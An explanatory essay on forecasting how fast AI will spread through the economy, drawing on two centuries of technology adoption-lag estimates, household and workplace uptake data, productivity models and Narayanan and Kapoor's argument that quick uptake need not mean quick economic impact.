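# Forecasting how fast AI will spread through the economy from two centuries of adoption lags

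## What adoption lags are and how they have fallen since 1800

Technology diffusion is the process by which people, firms and institutions take up a new technology and work it into their habits and organisation. A technology can take anywhere from a few years to a century to spread around the world. Economists compare technologies using the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its estimated arrival in a given country. Over the past two centuries, the typical lag has fallen from about a hundred years to less than ten.

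That trend now interests people who forecast artificial intelligence. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had users in almost every country within days. If newer technologies keep spreading faster than older ones, AI should spread very fast. It may also change the economy soon, but that is a separate prediction. An adoption lag only measures how long a country takes to start using a technology, and a lot more has to happen before the economy visibly changes.

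### From invention to economic impact

Electricity is a useful example because each stage of its spread took years. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, date its invention to 1882, when the first commercial power station opened on Pearl Street in New York. Generators and lamps already existed, so this is a loose use of "invention", but measuring a lag requires a starting date.

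Deployment means making a capability available to users, as when a power company runs a cable down a street and offers connections, or an AI company releases a model in an app. Uptake is the share of people or firms that use the technology at all. Electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households, according to the Economic Index report on AI use by Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude AI models.

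Uptake figures don't measure depth of use, which is how many hours adopters use a technology, or for how many tasks or business functions. A farmhouse with one light bulb and a farmhouse with a water pump, a refrigerator and a milking machine both count as electrified. When economists compare whole countries, they use the term "intensity of use" for how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to a reference group of countries.

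Economic impact is a measurable change in output, productivity or employment across an economy. The impact delay is the time between a technology's uptake and its measurable effect on productivity. General-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most industries use and which prompt further inventions in them, tend to need a great deal of complementary investment before they raise productivity. For AI, that means spending on training, software, data and reorganisation. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the example of the car, which needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories. Somebody also has to do the adoption work, which includes choosing a technology, integrating and testing it, training people, redesigning their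 jobs and getting approval.

The same stages apply to AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation by Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, classes large language models (the systems that underlie chatbots) as invention. It places products, such as a code editor with a built-in language model, at a separate stage, innovation. Individuals who build simple apps with such a tool are an example of early adoption. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and so would not start counting users when a laboratory first has a working model.

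### How economists estimate a lag

The share of a population using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, while most people wait to see how early adopters fare, then grows quickly, and finally levels off as the remaining non-users hold out. The economist Zvi Griliches documented this pattern in 1957 for hybrid corn in the United States, and later researchers found it for many other technologies.

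The S-curve is hard to use for comparing countries over two centuries. It requires counts of potential users and adopters, which nobody kept for most technologies in most places. It also leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, give the example of credit cards. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by transactions per cardholder, and the S-curve describes only the share.

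Countries recorded volumes, such as kilowatt-hours generated, tonnes of shipping, telegrams sent and computers in use. Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and colleagues collected these figures in the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) data set. Volumes depend on both how many users a technology has and how much each one uses it, and they seldom follow a neat S-curve. In a test that Comin and Mestieri describe, the S-curve fit poorly for 53% of 3,921 country-technology pairs. One common reason was that the ceiling kept rising, as when countries went on adding cars long after cars had become ordinary.

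In 1990 Uruguay generated as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so on this measure it was 41 years behind. Volume alone doesn't show whether Uruguay adopted electricity late or adopted it early but used little of it.

The way to separate these explanations is to look at the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the usage curves of different countries for the same technology look like copies of one curve that someone has slid sideways and down by different amounts. In simplified form the curve is:

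y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of usage in year t, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. The values of b and c depend on the technology and are the same for every country, while a and D vary by country. The full equation also adjusts for national income, because richer countries buy more of most things and pay higher wages to produce them.

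The lag is inside the logarithm, which climbs steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The slope of that term is c divided by the years since the technology arrived, so it is c/10 after ten years and c/50 after fifty. A late arrival therefore shifts the curve to the right, and in any given year the latecomer is on a steeper and more sharply bending part of it. Weak use lowers a, which shifts the whole curve down without changing its slope. Electricity usage in Uruguay would still be climbing steeply if electricity had arrived late, but its curve would be low and nearly straight if the country merely used little of it.

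The reason for the logarithm is in the underlying model, where Comin and Hobijn treat a technology as a stream of improved versions. The first few versions a country adopts raise the technology's productivity a lot and each later one adds proportionally less, so growth is fastest just after the technology arrives.

Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to American data, then kept b and c from that fit and searched for the a and D that best matched the data for each of the other countries. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimated arrival in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The level of use did not affect these dates. Japan got a later date than Argentina because its curve was steeper, even though it had more shipping relative to what the model expected. The Japanese estimate is less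 reliable than the other three because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet, and the smooth curve fits the record badly.

So an adoption lag is inferred from the bend in a long series of figures. WIPO loosely describes it as the time to a country's "first recorded adoption", but the method does not look for a record of first use. The inference also fails fairly often. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept 836, dropping estimates that had wide margins of error or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

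### Two centuries of shrinking lags

In the published version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They mainly wanted to explain why some countries are rich and others poor, and concluded that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

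Newer technologies spread faster, which is the finding that matters for forecasting. In the 2008 version, where the average lag was 47 years, a technology invented ten years later reached countries on average 4.3 years sooner after its invention. Lags shrank at nearly the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration started long before computers or post-war globalisation, which people often credit for it.

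In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a WIPO working paper with the same title as the chapter, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) updated the exercise by adding electric vehicles, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) to technologies from the older data. This gave them 31 technologies in 139 countries. For mobile networks, they counted everyone a network covered, including people who didn't use it. Of 2,233 country-technology pairs, 1,275 gave estimates that were plausible and precise enough to keep.

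Their average lag is 41 years. The difference from 45 says little about acceleration since 2010, because the two studies cover different sets of technologies. The comparison between technologies within the study is more informative:

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries | Mean lag (years) | Middle 80% of countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (cotton spinning) | 1779 | 25 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
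| Railway freight | 1825 | 38 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 to 10 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The negative figure for 4G is an artefact of the method, which allows an estimated arrival slightly before the invention. The working paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for post-2000 technologies, but this is inconsistent with the estimates, because only 3G and 4G date from after 2000 and their mean lags are 7 and 2 years.

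Adoption lags also came to differ less between countries as the average lag fell. Electricity reached the fastest tenth of countries within 19 years but took more than 71 years to reach the slowest tenth. For personal computers, the corresponding figures are 11 and 17 years.

To put a rate on the decline, Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention, with equal weight for each technology:

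ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The first number corresponds to a lag of about 77 years for something invented in 1820. The second means the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. At that rate it halves roughly every 62 years and falls by two thirds in a century. Comin and Mestieri had found almost the same rate, 1.06% a year, across 25 technologies with an average lag of 44 years. The two estimates share much of their data, so their agreement adds only modest support.

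Adoption lags started much longer in developing countries and fell faster there. In separate regressions, the lag fell by 0.68% a year in advanced economies and by 1.22% in developing ones. For a technology invented in 1820, where the fitted lines start, the estimated lag is about 39 years in advanced economies and 94 years in developing ones. Most of the worldwide decline came from developing countries catching up.

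The year of invention accounts for just under half of the variation in the logarithm of the adoption lag. Solar power, which the study dates to 1954, had an average lag of 56 years, far longer than the trend for its year of invention.

Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lags fall by 4.3 years per decade describes a straight line, which must eventually reach zero. Starting from the personal computer's lag of 14 years, it would do so for technologies invented around 2005. They themselves remarked that "this trend cannot go on forever". A constant percentage decline never reaches zero, so it is the more natural choice for extending the trend.

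### Why the trend tempts forecasters

Adoption lags have fallen steadily for 200 years, which is rare in economics, and AI appears to continue the decline. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT took days. WIPO's press release presents this finding under the heading "From adoption lags to real-time diffusion". WIPO offers the sensible explanation that the internet already existed, so nobody had to lay a cable or build a road before people could try a chatbot.

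The comparison between days for ChatGPT and 39 years for the car is inexact. The ChatGPT figure is the time until someone in a country had opened it, while the car figure is estimated from the bend in the curve of cars in use over decades. Nobody can yet estimate that kind of lag for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), so WIPO leaves it out of the lag data. The starting points also differ, because the ChatGPT count begins with a product release in November 2022, when machine learning was already decades old.

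Figures on AI uptake still fit the trend toward shorter lags. The share of American employees who report using AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, according to figures cited by Anthropic. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a group that researches AI progress, compares AI with technologies that spread through American households earlier, from electricity to the internet, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most of them. Some forecasters already extend trends in AI use itself. Anthropic (2026) calculated that use of its Claude models per person would be equal across American states in two to five years if the recent convergence continued.

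Language models can find technical information and adapt it to a user's own situation, which WIPO suggests could speed up the spread of technology in general. Earlier technologies such as the telegraph sped up the delivery of information, but the recipient still had to work out what to do with it.

People who start from this record hold three views on AI. Some extend the trend and expect AI to spread through the economy within years. Others hold the normal-technology view, named after Narayanan and Kapoor's work, that people may take up AI quickly while its economic impact still takes decades, because firms and institutions change slowly. A third group thinks AI can do much of its own adoption work and so break the historical pattern. The break would be most complete with a drop-in AI worker, a hypothetical AI that could join an organisation and learn a job as a new employee does, without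 anyone redesigning the job first.

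## The case that AI will spread within years

The simplest forecast for AI extends the trend across two centuries of earlier technologies. Fink and colleagues did not make this forecast, but their equation needs only the year of invention, and for AI it gives an adoption lag of about eight years. Forecasts based on how earlier technologies spread through American homes and offices put widespread use somewhat later, in the 2030s, but AI chatbots have already spread much faster than the forecast for homes.

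### Putting AI into the equation

The equation is

ln(lag) = a + b × (year of invention − 1820)

For the world as a whole, a is 4.350 and b is −0.0111. If AI's year of invention is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the calculation goes like this:

1. 2022 − 1820 = 202
2. 202 × −0.0111 = −2.242
3. 4.350 − 2.242 = 2.108
4. The lag is e^2.108, or about 8.2 years.

AI would therefore arrive in a typical country around 2030. Fink and colleagues also fitted the equation to parts of their data, and the answer for 2022 depends on which part one uses:

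| Data behind the line | a | b | Lag for an invention of 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries and technologies | 4.350 | −0.0111 | 8.2 |
| Advanced economies | 3.673 | −0.00678 | 10.0 |
| Developing economies | 4.538 | −0.0122 | 8.0 |
| Inventions before 1990 | 4.255 | −0.00923 | 10.9 |
| Inventions after 1990 | 11.96 | −0.0570 | 1.6 |

The only post-1990 technologies in the data are three generations of mobile network. Leaving them out raises the forecast from 8 years to 11, so the estimate of roughly a decade doesn't depend on the recent boom in mobile phones.

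Using only the mobile networks gives a lag of 1.6 years. Across those three generations the lag fell by 5.7% a year, halving every 12 years instead of every 62. Someone who thinks AI has more in common with 4G than with railways could defend this figure, though three versions of one technology are weak evidence of a trend.

The lag comes out shorter for developing economies than for advanced ones because the two lines cross around 1980. Few people would expect AI to reach Nigeria before Germany, so it is safer to treat the two figures as about equal.

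The choice of starting year changes the lag very little but moves the date of arrival. If the count starts in 2020, when OpenAI released the earlier language model GPT-3, the lag is 8.4 years and the arrival date is 2028.

### What American households did

Epoch AI used a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig showing the share of American households that had technologies such as electricity, the telephone and the microwave in each year. For each technology, Epoch AI measured how long it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. It then fitted a line for each threshold to see whether later technologies reached it faster.

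Adoption times shortened at the higher thresholds. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000. If the trend lines are extended to 2022, ChatGPT should have needed about 8 years to reach 10% uptake, 10.5 to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%.

ChatGPT spread much faster. Epoch AI estimates, from OpenAI's worldwide user numbers and the American share of visits to the website, that 10% of Americans used it weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later. Edison Research's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) put weekly use of chatbots of all kinds at 65% of American adults in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. On the household trend, that level would have been reached around 2035.

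The comparison isn't exact, because the old data count households and the new data count people. A household with one telephone counted as a telephone household even if only one person in it made calls, so this probably makes AI's lead look smaller than it is. But opening a free website once a week is a lower bar for adoption than paying an electrician to wire a house. Epoch AI also kept only technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes, so the forecast assumes that AI will too.

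The line for 10% uptake, unlike the others, doesn't fall. Later technologies took about as long as earlier ones to reach their first tenth of households, and only then spread faster. AI seems to have skipped this slow start. ChatGPT reached 30% about eight years ahead of the trend, and it had gained six of those years by the time it reached 10%. The old trend toward faster diffusion can't explain that early gain, since there was no such trend at the 10% mark.

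### Why AI could keep beating the trend

The country data contain a clue to why this happened. Some technologies arrived much sooner than the world line implies and others much later:

| Technology | Year of invention | Lag on the world line (years) | Estimated mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |
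| 3G | 2001 | 10 | 7 |
| 4G | 2009 | 10 | 2 |

In the WIPO chapter, Fink and colleagues attribute the slow spread of electric vehicles to their need for charging networks and grid capacity, and to late government incentives. Generative AI runs on phones, computers and internet connections that people already have. If the need for new infrastructure separates slow technologies from fast ones, AI belongs with the fast ones, and eight years is too long. AI does need new data centres, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of computing power for running models as one thing that could slow its spread. But AI companies build the data centres, and new users don't have to wait for one to be built near them.

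Price is another reason. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, point out that early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a contract with a service provider. ChatGPT has a free version and a better one available for a modest subscription. In April 2025, only about 20 million of its 500 million users were paying, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The low price partly reflects competition between AI companies that want to establish themselves early, so it could rise later.

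AI is also easy to start using. People can type or speak to it in ordinary language without specialised training, which Anthropic lists among the reasons for its fast adoption. Someone using an IBM PC in 1981 had to learn commands first.

Once people have AI, improved versions reach them quickly. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay to use models from many companies, almost all use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months of its release. Google's users switched less completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most common Gemini model after the 2.5 series came out, although its share fell below half within about a month. Both shifts were far faster than a factory could replace its machines. This matters for a forecast because AI's usefulness to its existing users can change a lot in a year without any new adoption.

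These reasons apply best to a person deciding alone, and the evidence from workplaces is less dramatic. Bick and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 working-age Americans in August and November 2024, using questions close to those the US government asked about computers in the 1980s. About 26% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, two years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of workers used a computer at work. Bick and colleagues conclude that AI has spread about as fast as the PC did at work, and clearly faster outside it.

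Employees can start using AI at work before their firm decides to adopt it, which may partly make up for slow employers. Bick and colleagues note that official surveys of firms found far less AI use than their own survey of workers did. The US Census Bureau put AI use among firms at only 5.4% in February 2024. Bick and colleagues also quote Aaron Levie, the head of the cloud storage company Box, who saw the same pattern in the early 2010s. Employees who disliked their company's document software signed up for Box on their own, and the IT department found out later.

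Epoch AI has a more optimistic figure for firms, based on data from Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards and can see what its customers buy. After adjusting for the mix of industries, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that close to 40% of American businesses paid for AI products. An S-curve fitted to the data reaches about 80% by 2028, though Epoch AI calls the fit naive and warns that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters. If the curve is roughly right, most American firms will be paying for AI within six years of ChatGPT's release.

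### From uptake to growth

Most of the researchers behind these figures don't forecast when AI will change the economy. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) state the trend most boldly in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, writing that "each generation of technology diffuses exponentially faster than the previous one". This is a fair description of their fitted line, though electric vehicles plainly don't fit it. They also distinguish having a technology from using it effectively. Epoch AI leaves open whether AI will keep spreading at its current rate, and mentions regulation and the need for firms to reorganise. Anthropic expects AI to follow the familiar pattern faster, with firms still needing time to restructure.

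Estimating AI's economic impact from its uptake requires a model of what AI does for the people who use it. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025), Arnon built one for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It starts with an adoption timeline based on four earlier technologies, each dated from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC (1981), the Netscape web browser (1995), Amazon's S3 cloud storage (2006) and the iPhone (2007). All four spread through American workplaces at a similar pace, reaching 40% to 50% of workers after ten years and then slowing sharply.

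Arnon extracted the pattern common to the four curves and extended it to 35 years after launch. On this timeline, firms work generative AI almost fully into production by about 2040, and a trickle of new adoption continues for decades. The timeline then enters a formula for total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

productivity gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of income from those tasks × adoption rate

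Arnon estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, but that firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. Multiplying the two gives 9.2% of GDP. Arnon projects that this share will grow to around 15% over two decades, because the exposed industries grow faster than the rest and automation becomes profitable for more tasks. The labour cost saving on each task starts at 25%, roughly the average from studies of customer service, programming and other work, and rises to 40%.

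With these inputs, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 points in 2027 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades as firms run out of new places to use AI profitably. Productivity and GDP are 1.5% higher in 2035 than they would have been without AI, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

So Arnon expects AI to spread through workplaces in less than two decades and still have a modest effect. If every firm adopted AI tomorrow for every task where it is currently profitable, and labour earned 60% of the income from those tasks, the one-time gain would be 0.092 × 0.25 × 0.6, or about 1.4%. In this model, faster adoption brings the gain sooner but doesn't change its size, which depends on how many tasks AI can do profitably and how much it saves on each.

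The adoption rate in the formula is a share of tasks, whereas the historical curves mostly count workers who use a technology at all, or who work in firms or industries that do. The model therefore uses how widely past technologies spread to estimate the share of tasks for which firms will adopt AI. It also has no separate term for a delay between adoption and impact, so a task yields its full saving as soon as a firm adopts AI for it. Both choices make the projected gains come sooner. But Arnon leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of invention, either of which could make the total gains much larger.

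Economists at the OECD used past technologies in a similar way and found a bigger effect. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, projects the share of firms that will use AI in their core business functions, not just for occasional tasks such as drafting an email. Its ten-year projections follow a slow curve modelled on electricity, a medium one on computers and the internet, and a fast one on mobile phones. By 2034, the share in the United States and three other leading countries is 30% on the slow curve and about 60% on the fast one.

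For the United States and Britain, they project that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Over ten years that compounds to a gain of between 4% and 14%. The top of the range is comparable to the roughly 1 to 1.5 points a year that computers and communications contributed during the American boom of the mid-1990s.

Only part of this range comes from the speed of adoption, because the medium and fast scenarios also assume more capable AI than the slow one. The medium and fast scenarios assume the same capabilities, and the estimate for the country that gains most rises from 1 point a year in the medium scenario to 1.3 in the fast one.

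Even the slow scenario of Filippucci and colleagues, in which only 30% of American firms use AI in their core functions, implies a larger productivity gain by the mid-2030s than Arnon projects. The two projections measure slightly different kinds of productivity, but much of the gap comes from their assumptions about what AI does once a firm has it. Filippucci and colleagues assume a 30% improvement on exposed tasks and do not apply Arnon's rule that only 23% of those tasks are worth automating. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within years therefore has to believe both that the adoption lag will be short and that AI will be able to do far more of the work, at a far greater saving, than Arnon assumes.

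## The normal-technology view that quick uptake need not mean quick impact

In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that making AI more capable would do little to speed up its economic impact. Their "normal" technologies include transformative ones such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

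### Four stages between a new method and its impact

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four successive stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and social norms change to suit the technology. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms. The table below extends this example to all four stages and adds the measures and speed limits from Narayanan's slides.

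| Stage | Example from law | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A new language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A legal research tool | Trials with working professionals | Capable models are still unreliable, and finishing a product takes long |
| Early adoption | Lawyers try the tool | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
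| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, and rules on legal advice change | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of American bar exam takers, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but this work is hard to benchmark because it takes judgement and has no single correct answer.

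Narayanan and Kapoor worry that researchers' tendency to follow fashion could slow progress in AI methods. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. They don't rely much on this limit, and say their forecast holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. This matters because models have improved quickly since they wrote.

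Products take longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, because a better car can drive in more conditions and collect the data that improve the next version. But developers had to expand that practice gradually to avoid endangering people, so the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system can often do a task long before people can rely on it to do so.

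In ordinary offices, the obstacle is more often unwritten knowledge. An AI product may have to learn how a particular firm works, and privacy rules may prevent its maker from applying that knowledge elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the amount of programming required. Social media companies use general machine learning models to recommend posts, but the systems around those models can still need about a million lines of code.

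The point about programming is much weaker than it was. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had written an operating system for $917. They criticised Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, but accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. If software gets that cheap to write, unwritten knowledge becomes a larger part of what limits products.

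The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, says this assumes that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use, and that getting there takes as long as it did for earlier technologies. Some people doubt that progress has to wait, suggesting that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have picked up general skills along the way and could then advance in other areas without much feedback from them.

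Individuals can try a product on the day it appears, but they need time to change their habits and learn where it fails. Organisations need longer, as factory owners did when they had to redesign whole factories before electricity paid off. Some organisations never make the change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Laws can speed up adoption. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of institutional change much less predictable than user behaviour, so the forecast of "decades" is less precise than it sounds.

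### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They are responding to the claim, usually based on user numbers, that AI is spreading at record speed. An AI company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

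Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first one, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are enthusiastic users themselves, found this number depressing.

The small share of ChatGPT users who used a thinking model every day is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 4% of users were paying in April 2025. If one subscriber in five had used a thinking model every day and nobody else had, the share would still have been below 1%. Professionals could easily have been heavy users without raising the overall share much.

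The barrier also fell quickly when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It switched between models automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as confirmation that products matter more than raw capabilities. But it also means that one product change led to an increase in about a month that users hadn't produced on their own in a year.

Doctors are another of their examples. In an American Medical Association survey, more than half of doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

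Narayanan and Kapoor criticize most harshly a popular chart of how long online services took to gain users, in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million in about two months. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter become useful only once other people have joined, so they tend to start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, but Threads was later a disappointment. Two months is too short for people to rearrange their work around a new tool, so the chart mainly shows how many people were curious.

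The chart also stops before growth slowed. A year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled, to 200 million users. But the slowdown didn't last, and most American adults now use a chatbot every week. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the first two months proved little, although the curious early users turned out to be a fair sign of wider adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that technologies spread any faster now than they used to. Bick and colleagues had found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the PC within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people used generative AI for at most 3.5% of working hours, and that a PC cost far more to try. People who bought one presumably meant to use it. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by depth of use, though they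 give no figures for the hours people spent on early PCs. The two-century fall in adoption lags can't settle this, because lags don't measure depth of use.

AI adoption does feel faster. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias, but later changed their minds. In the 1990s, people put off by the price of a PC had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they bought one. Now people can try a new use of AI the day they hear about it, so they constantly have to decide whether to bother, and mostly they decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think the constant decisions make it feel dramatically faster.

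### Slow change where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. In an earlier paper with colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions about their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most of the tools used regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

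"AI as Normal Technology" attributes the lag largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testers don't foresee. The lag may also reflect a lack of benefit. If complex models predict people's futures little better than simple ones, people who use such predictions lose little by keeping the old methods. The lag could then shrink once something clearly better became available.

Proponents of the normal-technology view give the example of a tool that failed in unforeseen ways at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

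One of the variables the sepsis tool used to make predictions was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That variable is an excellent clue in old patient records but useless in a ward, because a doctor who has already ordered the antibiotics doesn't need the warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that tested the tool using only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The tool was no more accurate than a coin toss.

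This is good evidence that medical AI is hard to test, but it fits poorly with slow diffusion, because hospitals had widely adopted the tool, despite the high stakes, before outside researchers found the problem. Doctors will also accept a sepsis tool that works. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health. TREWS caught a much larger share of cases than other AI tools, more clinicians adopted it, and patients got their first antibiotic order sooner. But it drew on eight years of research, which is closer to the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

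### Why better AI would not remove the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving but doubt this will speed up its economic impact much, because AI often accelerates steps that weren't bottlenecks. Earlier technologies have already made many of those steps quick, while regulation and other outside constraints limit how fast the slower steps can go.

Suppose finding a new drug takes three years and testing it on patients takes seven. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven, and no further improvement in discovery could shorten it.

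Sometimes speeding up one step of a process benefits nobody overall. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, each has more to read and neither gains an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor see such arms races in legal services and scientific research.

Narayanan uses radiology as an example of a profession that capable AI was supposed to end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan can't find any skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain the projected growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

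Many of the remaining limits therefore lie outside the AI system. An AI could improve its own design and become far better at reading scans, but this wouldn't change who is liable for a missed tumour. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so produces ever better AI. In 2025 they thought researchers were far from achieving this. They also argued that firms, laws and the need for real-world experiments would still limit its effects.

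But in a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because if the important limits are outside AI, self-improvement should make little difference to them. So they seem to give some weight to the idea that a sufficiently capable AI could get past those limits, which is close to what critics such as the writer Scott Alexander believe.

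### The view in late 2026 and how to test it

On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They want to take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and complain that many AI executives consider only the potential while defenders of existing institutions consider only the bottlenecks.

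Kapoor and colleagues still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will, though their four theses don't include a number of years. They put more emphasis than before on removing the bottlenecks. People often dismiss predictions of rapid cures because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Because the delay depends partly on policy, forecasters can't determine its length from the record of past technologies.

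Kapoor and colleagues have also made AI self-improvement, once marginal to their work, their top research priority. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. One round of tests is limited evidence about models that keep improving, and they plan to repeat it regularly.

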